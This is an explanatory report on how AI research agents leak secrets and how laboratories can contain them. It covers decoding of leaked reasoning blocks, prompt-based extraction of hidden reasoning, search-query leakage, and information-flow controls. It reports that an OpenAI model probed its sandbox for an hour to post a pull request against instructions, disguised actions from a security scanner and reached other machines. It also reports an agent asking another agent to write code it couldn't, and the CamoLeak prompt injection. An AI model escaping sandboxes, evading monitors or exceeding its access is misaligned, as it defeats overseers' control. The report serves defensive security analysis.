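Only 16 of the 126 credentials appeared solely in the hidden reasoning, and the owners could have found the other 110 by searching their own logs. Panfilov and colleagues argue that cleaning the visible text would not have been enough, because the hidden reasoning blocks would still have contained all of the credentials. They also found that cleaning could cause a leak, because an agent asked to remove secrets from a session sometimes listed them in its hidden reasoning first.

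The counts are approximate because an AI model did the labelling and counted any string with the form of a real credential, whether or not it still worked. About 5% of sessions contained at least one sensitive item. The true share may be higher because the second, stricter check covered only 6,950 of the 27,165 blocks that the first check flagged.

### How accurate the recovered text was

The researchers had no original traces to compare with their decoded ones, so they checked the decoded traces' lengths against the token counts that providers report when they charge for reasoning. On 120 programming problems, the decoded traces were mostly very close to the reported length for all the models tested. This makes it unlikely that the decoding model was summarising or leaving out large parts, but a trace of the right length can still contain wrong words.

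A benchmark with an invented person allowed a better check of the recovered content, because the researchers knew that person's details in advance. The researchers recovered the name and email address from the reasoning of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the password or session token only from Opus. GPT-5.5's reasoning may never have included the password or token, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean that decoding failed.

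Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces would have cost about $720, which is within the $1,000 budget of the least capable attacker in RAND's framework. Someone working from published logs didn't have to query the stronger model, so a provider watching that model for suspicious requests might not have seen any sign of the attack.

### Getting a model to show its reasoning directly

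In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) asked whether a user could get a model to put its reasoning in its visible answer, without using an encrypted block. Their prompts contained worked examples that presented the reasoning as the output of an ordinary coding task. They mainly tested open-weight models, so they could record the hidden trace and compare it directly with the reasoning in the visible answer.

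They measured how much wording the two traces shared in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they simply asked Qwen3-14B to repeat its reasoning, the overlap on 500 questions was 0.13. With their best prompt, it was 0.48. In a later comparison of six models, the overlap ranged from 0.19 to 0.64.

Lu and colleagues trained a small student model on the visible reasoning to test whether it was useful. The student's score rose from 71.0% to 75.8% on a set of mathematics problems, and from 2.2% to 13.3% on a harder competition. They report that, averaged across benchmarks, training on the reasoning was 2.09 times as good as training on answers alone. That ratio overstates the benefit, because training on answers alone cut the student's score on the first set from 71.0% to about 25%.

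They also ran the same questions several times. A visible trace overlapped with the hidden trace from its own run by 0.197, and with hidden traces from other runs by 0.181. The method therefore seems to reveal how a model tends to reason about a question more than what it produced in a particular run. A competitor could use it to copy some of a model's ability, but not to find out what someone else's agent worked on last month, which decoding a published block could reveal.

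The main text of *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* rules out tests on commercial models, but an appendix reports one on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. A larger student model trained on Gemini's visible reasoning improved from 77.9% to 81.9% on the same math problems. Nobody outside Google could check how closely the visible reasoning matched Gemini's hidden reasoning.

### What this means for research secrets

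An encrypted block can hold both the provider's secrets about how its model reasons and the customer's secrets that the model was reasoning about. The customer can post the block anywhere, outside the provider's control, without being able to check what is in it.

Before a laboratory publishes an agent's log alongside a paper, an editor might remove an unpublished training setting from the visible text. The log's hidden reasoning block may still contain the model's comparison of that setting with three others. The editor couldn't rely on the provider's summary to reveal this, because the summary can differ from the reasoning. On one competition problem, Claude Opus 4.8's summary described working through the geometry step by step, but in the decoded trace the model began by recognising the problem and stating an answer from memory.

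The editor also has to judge the risk before anyone has found the flaw. Less than eleven weeks after the original post, Green reported in an update that others had built a working attack. Logs already published by then became readable, and their owners couldn't recall the copies other people had downloaded.

If a laboratory's internal models used portable blocks, the same flaw could let a researcher with access to the log store decode reasoning from a compartment she wasn't allowed to enter. Neither paper tested this.

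Neither paper showed anyone stealing a laboratory's research methods. Panfilov and colleagues searched for credentials, personal information and technical identifiers, so their labelling would have missed a training recipe. A laboratory is also unlikely to post its most sensitive sessions on GitHub. A stolen credential might give access to a private repository, but the researchers deleted the credentials they found after counting them.

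In one experiment, the researchers planted an instruction in a hidden block near the end of a public log, in which an agent was working out how to improve a model after its main training. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the session, it kept notes on its research methods and uploaded them to the researchers' server after every change. The task was a public benchmark, so no laboratory lost anything, but the experiment shows that a team could leak its methods by continuing a stranger's log as well as by publishing its own.

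The researchers also looked for signs that some developers had already trained on hidden reasoning. They gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the first 1% of Opus 4.8's trace for each of 30 questions. Kimi's visible answers became more like Opus's on 29 of them, while a second open-weight model, Inkling, hardly changed. Panfilov and colleagues call this suggestive but say it can't establish distillation. Even if Kimi's developers trained on Claude's output, they could have obtained it in other ways.

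### How well the fixes work

Before publishing, the researchers reported the attack to the three model providers and to Microsoft and Hugging Face. All three providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attack no longer worked. Several changes could explain this, such as rejecting other customers' blocks or training the cheaper models to refuse, and some would leave more gaps than others.

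*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper from the following month, leaves some doubt about how complete the fixes were. It used the same approach on GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more than 99% of the traces it recovered matched the reported length. This shows that two providers still had a gap only if the researchers collected the traces after the fixes.

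The easiest fix that Panfilov and colleagues propose is to bind each block to an account. The provider would include the customer's identity in the data that the authentication code covers, then reject the block if a different customer sends it. Other customers then couldn't use a published block. But customers could still decode their own blocks to train a rival model, and if a whole company shares one identity, one team could still decode another team's blocks.

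Binding to a session is stricter but harder, because customers have good reasons to move reasoning around. They branch a conversation, shorten a long one, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. The proposed design gives each block a tag that depends on the block before it. Leaving out some random values added for security, the rule is:

tag of block n + 1 = H(user, session, H(block n))

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. If someone moves a block to another account or session, or puts it after a different block, the tag no longer matches. The tag makes theft harder but doesn't rule it out, because someone could still pass the session check by replaying the whole conversation in order.

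Neither kind of binding protects blocks that providers have already issued. To protect those, the provider has to retire the old keys and refuse to decrypt anything that depends on them. This protects even copies that the owner has lost track of, as long as nobody has already decoded them, but it also stops customers from resuming old sessions. The researchers therefore suggest accepting old blocks for a limited period while verified owners exchange them for new ones. During that period, published logs stay exposed unless the provider blocks the attack in some other way.

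Providers could instead keep the reasoning on their own servers and give the customer only a random identifier. A published log would then contain no reasoning to decode. The provider would need more storage and a more complicated system. It would also still have to check who was using the identifier, or a stranger could submit one copied from a published log. A laboratory using an outside model would also leave more of its agents' reasoning with the provider.

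All these fixes are limited because the model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue the work, so a user with legitimate access can try to coax that reasoning out. Training a model to refuse can also reduce its performance. In Lu and colleagues' tests, one such defence cut the overlap for Qwen3-14B from 0.48 to 0.15, but the share of answers that matched the reference fell from about 34% to 13%. Other routes do not rely on stored reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) studies whether a model with its built-in reasoning switched off or minimised will reason inside a tool that the customer supplies.

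A laboratory can delete the blocks itself before sharing a log, without waiting for its provider. Human readers lose nothing, since they couldn't read the blocks anyway, but nobody can then resume the session with its reasoning intact. Cleaning the visible text is harder, because the details that identify a customer or a project may also explain a failure. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) measures this trade-off by testing both what an exported log discloses and how well someone can still diagnose a fault from it.

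## A research model that posted its work on public GitHub

The developers whose encrypted reasoning leaked had chosen to publish their logs, but by mid-May 2026 an internal OpenAI model had published a research result on its own, despite instructions to post only to Slack.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the incident. OpenAI built the model to work alone for very long periods and credits it with disproving a conjecture in geometry. It was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), entrants in this part of the contest all use the same model and data, and may change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights to reduce its errors) and a few related settings. A good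 entry is therefore a small piece of a training recipe.

OpenAI's model developed PowerCool, a schedule for shrinking the corrections towards the end of training, which improved the result significantly. Under the contest's instructions, entrants submit results as a pull request, a proposed change to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone can read it. The model followed those instructions instead of OpenAI's. Its test environment should have blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up on the pull request at that point, but this model spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one.

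OpenAI attributes the incident to two conflicting instructions and a model persistent enough to carry out the wrong one. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It doesn't say whether this model forgot the Slack rule or remembered it but gave the contest's rule priority. Better memory wouldn't help in the second case.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, and together they lowered the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI training tools, was running Opus on the contest, and Opus found the pull request, used the idea and credited it.

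Prime Intellect's experiment suggests why a leaked idea is so useful to other people's agents. Its agents did about 10,000 training runs and were very good at tuning and combining known methods. When the researchers required new ideas, the agents failed to improve on the baseline at all. An agent like this gains a lot from someone else's discovery. (It also has to notice the discovery, and neither of Prime Intellect's agents reliably checked for new pull requests once a run had started.)

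OpenAI doesn't report that the pull request exposed anything confidential beyond the technique, such as private code, data or weights. PowerCool was unpublished and helped other people train a model in fewer steps, so it was a research secret, though probably a minor one. OpenAI has since named it publicly and linked to the entries that used it. METR (2026) warns that training a model with 124 million parameters, as in the contest, is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. The loss was small mainly because the model happened to be working on a public contest.

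### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and other incidents. In another, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised its actions to evade a security scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable.

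It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. It also built a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause the work and alert the user. Users got better tools for inspecting what the model had done in a session.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, but OpenAI gives no figures. It judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model had no good reason to connect to its user's other machines but did so, and it also tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. A laboratory whose teams keep their research secret from one another would probably judge that case more severe.

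OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It published that report on 20 July, the same day it linked agents in a separate evaluation to the Hugging Face break-in, so the report is best read as covering only this deployment.

### Searches that reveal private documents

An agent doesn't have to publish anything to disclose a secret. Whenever it searches the web, it sends its queries to another company.

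Suppose a laboratory has secretly begun to do reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, with numbers stored in only four bits to save computing power. The runs keep collapsing after a few days. An agent looking into the problem sends three searches in one afternoon:

- rounding error when adding many 4-bit numbers
- reward drops suddenly late in reinforcement learning
- speed of random rounding on recent Nvidia chips

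None of these queries contains a codename or a confidential number, and a student could have sent any of them. But someone at the search provider who read them together could guess that the laboratory is trying four-bit reinforcement learning, that its runs fail late, and that it suspects rounding errors and is considering a particular remedy. They couldn't be certain, since one account may carry several people's searches. Still, a rival who heard this guess would know what to try and what might go wrong.

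*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers, most of them at the business-software company ServiceNow, wrote 1,001 chains of questions about three fictional companies. Some questions needed the company's private documents and others needed the web. The answer to one question usually supplied a detail for the next, which made the agent more likely to put private facts into its searches. A second AI model saw only the searches and tried to work out what the documents contained.

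Gurung and Pardinas (2026) give an example in a ServiceNow article, also called *MosaicLeaks*. An agent at a fictional healthcare firm, MediConn, had to find out which technology company disclosed an attack in January 2024. That question contains nothing private, but the agent's earlier steps had concerned MediConn's move to the cloud. Its searches mentioned enough about those steps for an observer to conclude that the firm had moved 70% of its infrastructure by January 2025.

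The observer could learn at three levels. It could guess what the agent was researching, answer a question about the private documents, or state a true private fact without being given a question. Gurung and colleagues count a task as a leak only at the second or third level. This is too lenient for a research laboratory, because the three searches about rounding revealed what the agent was researching, which is only the first level.

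The researchers tested six open-weight models and found frequent leaks across sizes and families. They then trained one of the smaller ones, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways.

| Version of the model | Chains fully solved | Chains that leaked | Web searches per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained to solve the tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

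Training the model only for success made it search almost twice as often, which gave the observer more searches to learn from. A laboratory that rewards its research agents only for good answers could make them leak more without noticing, because the answers would not show the leakage.

The privacy training used a second small model that estimates the probability, P, that a set of searches reveals something private. Each time the agent sent a new batch of searches, it received this penalty:

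penalty = max(0, P(new) − 0.5, P(all) − max(P(earlier), 0.5))

Here "earlier" means the agent's recent searches, and "all" means those searches plus the new batch. Suppose the earlier searches score 0.4, the new batch scores 0.3 on its own, and together they score 0.8. Neither set would draw a penalty alone, but the agent receives a penalty of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the new batch because it supplied what the earlier searches had not revealed. When Gurung and colleagues penalized only batches that leaked on their own, 15.1% of chains still leaked.

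After this training, the agent named the company in 16.8% of its searches instead of 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3% instead of 17.3%. This works well against an observer who doesn't know who is searching, but omitting the name would protect much less when the search provider can tell from the customer's account, as it often can.

The leak rates also depend on which model acts as observer and judge. Gurung and colleagues repeated the test on 100 chains with Claude Opus 4.7 in both roles. It found leaks in 52.0% of the original model's chains and 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's, compared with 38.3% and 7.3% when they used their earlier observer and judge. In a few years, a stronger observer may be able to learn still more from the same stored searches.

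MosaicLeaks is a stress test, and ordinary research would probably leak less often. The researchers selected questions that were hard to search for without using the private detail, and they gave the observer every search in order, with no other traffic mixed in. They trained only models of up to seven billion parameters, so the training's effect on a large research agent is unknown.

### Messages that say too much

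An agent can also reveal confidential information to the wrong colleague. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 simulated office tasks. In each, an agent searched through emails, chats and meeting records, then wrote to a specific person on its user's behalf. The records normally contained four items that were essential to the message and four that the recipient shouldn't learn, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept.

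The nine models tested disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks, depending on the model. Models that conveyed more of the essential information tended to disclose more sensitive information, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed sensitive items least often, but partly because it did the task poorly, passing on only 53% of what the recipient needed.

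A useful agent can still be discreet. Grok-3 had the most violations, and GPT-4.1 conveyed almost exactly as much with about half as many.

GPT-5 disclosed more when users told it that the task was important and that it should be thorough, an instruction researchers often give their agents. When users also listed useful sources without checking them for sensitive material, the violation rate nearly doubled, and the agent conveyed slightly less of the information it was supposed to share. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, apparently because they found more of the sensitive details. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason helped only a little.

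The tasks covered legal, financial and technical records rather than AI research. An AI model wrote most of the material and judged the results, although it agreed with human judges 83% to 91% of the time. Models were generally more careful with outsiders than with colleagues, which is reassuring about leaks to competitors but less so about leaks between a laboratory's own teams.

Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested newer models that operate a computer directly, and found that an agent can leak information even when it fails to finish its task. GPT-5.4 leaked without finishing in 5.1% of scenarios, and Kimi-K2.6 in 22.2%.

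Agents may find research secrets harder to recognise than the personal data in most privacy tests. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), agents protected health, tax and credit card details better than information under broader privacy rules, such as records of a student's performance. A medical diagnosis looks sensitive wherever it appears, but an agent needs to know something about the competition to see why a number such as a filtering threshold matters.

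### Anthropic's "undercover" instructions

One way to make up for this is to tell the agent what counts as secret. An accident in spring 2026 showed how Anthropic had done so.

On 30 March, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its coding agent, that included a file meant for internal debugging. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file led to the program's full source code, in nearly 2,000 files. Anthropic withdrew the update, but developers had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

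The code contained instructions for Claude Code to follow when Anthropic staff use it on public software projects. Botcrawl's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source in npm Package* describes screenshots of a block headed "UNDERCOVER MODE – CRITICAL". The block tells the agent to leave internal information out of pull requests and the short messages that accompany code changes. The forbidden items include model codenames such as Capybara and Tengu, the version numbers of unreleased models, and the names of internal projects and Slack channels.

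Tenki, which sells code-review software, quotes a code comment saying that the mode "guards against model codename leaks". WaveSpeed's *Claude Code Undercover Mode* interprets the purpose the same way. Tenki considers that purpose reasonable but objects that the mode also requires the agent to hide that it is an AI, so the people who run a public project can't tell who wrote a change.

The wording of the instructions comes from these technical sites, and the larger outlets confirm the leak. Anthropic told Axios and Fortune (2026) that it was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. That statement explains how the code leaked but not why the company wrote the instructions.

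The instructions named some of the secrets they protected, so anyone who obtained the code learned that Capybara was a model codename. The name was already public by then. Days earlier, Fortune had reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement that used the name. Whether the agent kept the secrets made no difference in either case, because people had put the material where outsiders could find it.

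### Instructions or limits

Instructions are easy to write, and they suit an agent that has to write in public, since a laboratory can't simply block everything the agent sends. They can also cover a broad idea, such as not hinting at unreleased work, that would be hard to build into a filter.

But instructions work only as well as the model follows them, and their measured effect is modest. In Fu and colleagues' test, a prompt telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut its violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also lowered the share of essential information it conveyed from 93% to 81%. In MosaicLeaks, a prompt that explained the danger reduced Qwen's leaks from 34.0% to 25.5%. The effect varied a lot between models, and seems to have come mostly from the models searching less rather than more carefully. The model that posted to GitHub did so even though it had a plain instruction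 about a single destination.

A limit on where an agent can send data doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, though it does depend on the people who build it. OpenAI's limit also failed, but it stopped the earlier models completely and delayed this one by an hour, long enough for a monitor or a member of staff to step in. An agent that only has to ignore an instruction may need just a second to send the data out.

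Limiting where an agent can send data doesn't help when the agent has permission to use the channel, as it did for every search in MosaicLeaks. A laboratory can also filter what the agent sends. Gurung and colleagues removed every named person, company and place from the privacy-trained model's searches, which cut leaks to 1.1% and the share of solved chains from 58.1% to 52.6%. The same filter would remove little except "Nvidia" from the three searches about rounding, so they would still reveal the laboratory's research direction.

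The small model that scored searches during training could in principle act as an alarm, but it isn't accurate enough to rely on. In tests, it missed about a quarter of the leaks, and nearly four in ten of its alarms were false.

For much research, a laboratory could avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of published papers and public code and letting agents search that. Gurung and colleagues similarly used a fixed collection of web pages instead of the live web in their experiments. The copy would go out of date, and agents would sometimes need a page it lacked, but a search provider would see only those few requests.

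Public contributions need a different arrangement. An agent could prepare a change without being able to send it, a separate program could check the text against a list of codenames that the agent never sees, and a person would then approve the change. The codename check would have stopped the names on Anthropic's list. A reviewer who knew about the Slack rule would have stopped OpenAI's pull request, but another reviewer might have approved it, since PowerCool had no codename on any list and looked like a small improvement to a training schedule.

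## Applying need-to-know rules to research agents

An agent that serves a whole team may have wider access than any of its members, and may reveal a secret to the wrong colleague by answering one person's question from another person's files. Checking what the agent sends out of the company doesn't prevent this.

*The Agent Access Model*, an article by Silverlock on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, describes two colleagues, Alice and Bob, who share an agent. Only Alice may see revenue figures. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks it a question. Drawing on that source would leak information to Bob, but restricting the agent to sources both can read would make it less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that fully solves this problem.

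An outsider can also use an agent's access through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent will read. Omer Mayraz of the firm Legit Security did this with CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat. He put instructions in hidden comments, and the assistant followed them. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, Mayraz could make the assistant leak cloud-service keys and undisclosed bugs from private repositories. Underhill (2025), in *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*, gives the flaw's severity as 9.6 out of 10.

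The data left through images in the chat. GitHub's fix of 14 August 2025 turned images off altogether, according to the software vendor MintMCP. That blocked this route but left the assistant with the same access to private code. Mayraz demonstrated the flaw on a commercial coding tool, and a laboratory's internal assistant would have the same problem if it read text from people who didn't have the same access.

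### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent that logs in as the person it works for has that person's access until the login ends, and the access records may not show whether the agent or the person opened a file.

In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, explains how the company divides its agents. Some have their own identity, with just enough access for a single job. Others use an employee's credentials while she is at the keyboard, and she is accountable for what they do. He thinks accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses a person's access rights in systems that the person isn't watching. A research agent that works overnight with an employee's credentials is one such case.

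Silverlock would give every task its own credential. Each credential records which agent is acting, for whom and on what task, and expires when the task ends. It works only with a second key that the model never receives, so a thief who copies the credential alone can't use it. Under this scheme, the credentials that Panfilov and colleagues found in published agent logs would mostly have been useless by the time anyone read the logs.

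The credential should carry only the rights that the agent and its user have in common. Suppose an agent has clearance for the data, evaluation and training compartments, and works for a researcher with clearance for data and evaluation. Its rights for her task are the intersection of the two sets:

{data, evaluation, training} ∩ {data, evaluation} = {data, evaluation}

Silverlock also limits these rights to those listed in a template that someone has approved for the task. If the researcher only wants to compare two test scores, the template might list only the evaluation compartment. The agent then can't open data files, although both it and the researcher normally could. The agent can't widen its rights during the task, so someone has to authorise a new task if it needs more access.

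Agents can get around this rule by asking one another for help. Clinton describes an agent that handles emergencies in Anthropic's production systems. It could read logs, post to Slack and write documents, but it couldn't change code. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, before the responsible human had arrived, the agent asked another agent over Slack to write a fix. The other agent wrote it, and a person reviewed the change before it went live.

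Clinton considers this a success, and Anthropic's agents now routinely work together this way. But an agent without access to the training compartment could ask for information from one that has it in the same way. To keep the secret, the second agent would have to use the original researcher's access rights rather than its own, so the researcher's identity must accompany the request from agent to agent. Existing login standards can record this chain, but Silverlock says they work less well for several handovers, or for a task with several users, than for a single handover.

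### Labels that stay with the text

Access rights control which files an agent can open, but not what it may do with their contents. Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to restrict where that data, and anything derived from it, may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system Microsoft researchers built to do this for agents.

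One kind of label in FIDES lists the people who may read a piece of text. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only people on both lists may read anything derived from the two:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced a given sentence in its output. FIDES therefore treats all of the input as an influence and gives the output the combined label of everything in the model's context, meaning all the text it has received so far. As the agent reads more, the list of permitted readers can shrink but never grow.

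FIDES checks the labels just before the agent uses a tool. It allows a message only if everyone who would receive it is on the list of people allowed to read the text. A summary that only B and C may read can go to a chat between those two, but not to a channel that also includes D. Ordinary software makes this check, so a persuasive argument in a document can't change the result.

A separate label marks text as trusted or untrusted. If untrusted text could have influenced the agent's decision, FIDES can block important actions such as a payment. This limits prompt injection even when the attacker has misled the model.

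Reading one restricted file would normally tighten the label on the rest of the session. To avoid this, FIDES can store the file and show the model only a name for it. The model can still use a tool to send the named file to the training lead. If the task depends on the file's contents, the model can query a separate model that has no tools, and can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.

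*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which separates the plan from the data. One model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter then runs the program, labels each input with its origin and checks every tool call against the rules. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes how this limits outside data's influence on the agent's actions.

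A sandbox, which confines an agent to a limited part of a computer, often can't stop confidential data from leaving through a channel it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected instruction can send out confidential data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL also checks where the message's contents came from. But it uses a restricted version of Python, and some features of that language make it hard to prove in advance where information can go, so the paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

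### What the FIDES tests showed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. They used GPT-4o for most tests and ran every attack against each task in the same setting. Against an ordinary agent with no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES reduced this to 21 even with its checks off, because it hid untrusted text from the model, and to zero with the checks on.

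The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the four settings weighted equally, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. An ordinary agent with the checks, but without FIDES's way of hiding text, completed 42%. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, which reasons at more length, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

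Both models are old, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes with the hidden files. But even a better model would fail the tasks that the rules are designed to block. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted.

FIDES has the most difficulty when the agent's next step depends on a document's contents. This was true of only 5% of the office tasks, but about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Research is likely to be worse still, since an agent usually has to study one experiment's result before choosing the next. Hiding the result in a named file doesn't help much if the model has to read it to decide what to do.

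The tests don't show whether FIDES can keep one colleague's secrets from another. AgentDojo has no security clearances, so the researchers inferred who could read an email from its sender and recipients. They also hid text only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The loss of 34 points is therefore only a rough indication that strict checks can hurt performance, not an estimate of how much compartments would hinder a laboratory.

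FIDES also doesn't try to stop an agent's choices from revealing secrets. Suppose an agent reads a secret training report and immediately cancels twenty jobs on a shared cluster. It has sent no text, but a colleague watching the queue can guess that the method failed. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because preventing it would mean blocking almost every visible action an agent takes after reading something secret.

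*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which introduces a later system called NeuroTaint, tests how much this matters. FIDES caught 17 of the 40 cases in which data influenced an agent only through its choice of action, and NeuroTaint caught 37. In 140 cases in which nothing had spread, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. But NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 control cases with several sources or overlapping topics, while FIDES did so in nine. A laboratory with overlapping compartments could therefore see many false alarms.

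### One summary, two compartments

Ruth, the researcher in the earlier example, has clearance for data and evaluation. Her colleague Tom has clearance for both of those and for training. He asks an agent why last week's training run did better than the one before, and the agent reads a report from the data team and a log from the training team.

The agent's summary inherits both labels, so only people with clearance for both compartments may read it. Tom has both clearances, but Ruth does not. When Tom tells the agent to post the summary in the project's channel, the check blocks the message because Ruth is in the channel. It would do so even if every sentence came from the data report, since the software can't rule out that the training log influenced the wording.

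Ruth needs to know whether the new data mixture helped, but not how the training team set up the run. The agent drafts a shorter version that omits the training schedule and settings: "Mixture B reached the target score with 15% fewer tokens than mixture A." The owner of the training compartment reads this sentence and approves it for Ruth's channel.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a way to record such an approval so that it covers only one exact text, one destination and one use, and has a deadline. If the agent adds even a word afterwards, the check blocks the text because it no longer matches the approved version. The original summary keeps both labels, so next week's version needs its own approval.

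The owner still has to judge what Ruth could work out from the sentence. It may reveal a secret only when she combines it with something released earlier, as when a token count is combined with a model's size. To catch this, the owner would need a record of everything she has received from other compartments.

### How labels accumulate

If Tom's agent keeps its summary in memory, its next task may start with the data and training labels already attached. When it opens an evaluation file, its work gets the evaluation label too. After a few weeks, an agent that helps with many projects may have so many labels that it can't tell most of its users anything.

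The number of people allowed to read a text can fall quickly as the text draws on more compartments. In a laboratory with 200 researchers, where each compartment admits a random half of them, a text that draws on *n* compartments would have about 200 × (1/2)ⁿ permitted readers. That leaves 25 people after three compartments, six after five and fewer than one after eight. The decline would be slower in a real laboratory, because senior staff and close colleagues tend to share the same clearances.

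*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect, known as label creep, in a simulation that used no language models. In most of the tests, groups of agents worked through tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced secret data. Once an agent had seen a secret, everything it did carried the stricter label.

With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, routing messages through a central coordinator put the stricter label on about 5% more of all calls than direct communication did, because the coordinator acquired the label just by passing messages on. The label spread less when there were more agents or when only a few of them had the sensitive tools.

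But security staff have to watch every connection between agents. Five agents that are all directly linked have 10 connections, and twenty have 190. Gregory and colleagues also found that labels spread considerably even when agents communicated in the best possible way, and concluded that a laboratory needs a safe way to relax labels.

A system can also avoid adding unnecessary labels. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates which inputs an output depends on by using the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input. In calls to language models from open-source programs, 12–14% of inputs didn't affect the output. When allowed to miss about 1% of the real dependencies, Sightline correctly identified 44–66% of these inputs. In a separate test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels.

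Most inputs did affect the output, so Sightline would have removed labels from only about 5–9% of all inputs in the open-source programs. The risk of missing a dependency also grows with the number of dependencies. If an agent's work contained 100 real dependencies and Sightline had an independent 1% chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A missed dependency doesn't always expose a secret, but when it does, the laboratory can't undo the exposure.

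### Why software can't approve every release

A laboratory running thousands of agents would want software to approve most reduced summaries. Another language model could do this, but it could misinterpret the text or follow instructions inside it. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses a model to find relevant evidence but doesn't let the model's explanation authorise a release. If sources disagree about a label, SafeFlow keeps all the labels.

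Ordinary software can safely approve only very simple data. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), trusted code can release a file path, a time interval or a choice from a short list, but free text remains restricted. FIDES similarly lets a laboratory set looser rules for yes-or-no answers. These limits work well against prompt injection because an attacker can't fit a useful instruction into a yes or no.

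Limits on answer length work less well for research secrets, which can be as short as the answers allowed. The answer to "Did four-bit training work?" may be the whole secret. Ruth could also find a filtering threshold by asking whether it is above 0.5, then repeatedly asking whether it is above the middle of the remaining range. Ten such questions can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible values. The software would have to limit her total questions across all the agents she uses, and detect when she and a colleague split the questions between them.

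People would therefore have to approve many of the releases, and they get careless when there are too many. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests, and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Those requests mostly concerned commands on the users' own machines. A compartment's owner has more reason to refuse a request, but her own research leaves her less time to review it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, lists how to relax labels safely among the field's open problems.

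### Shared memory, messages and old sessions

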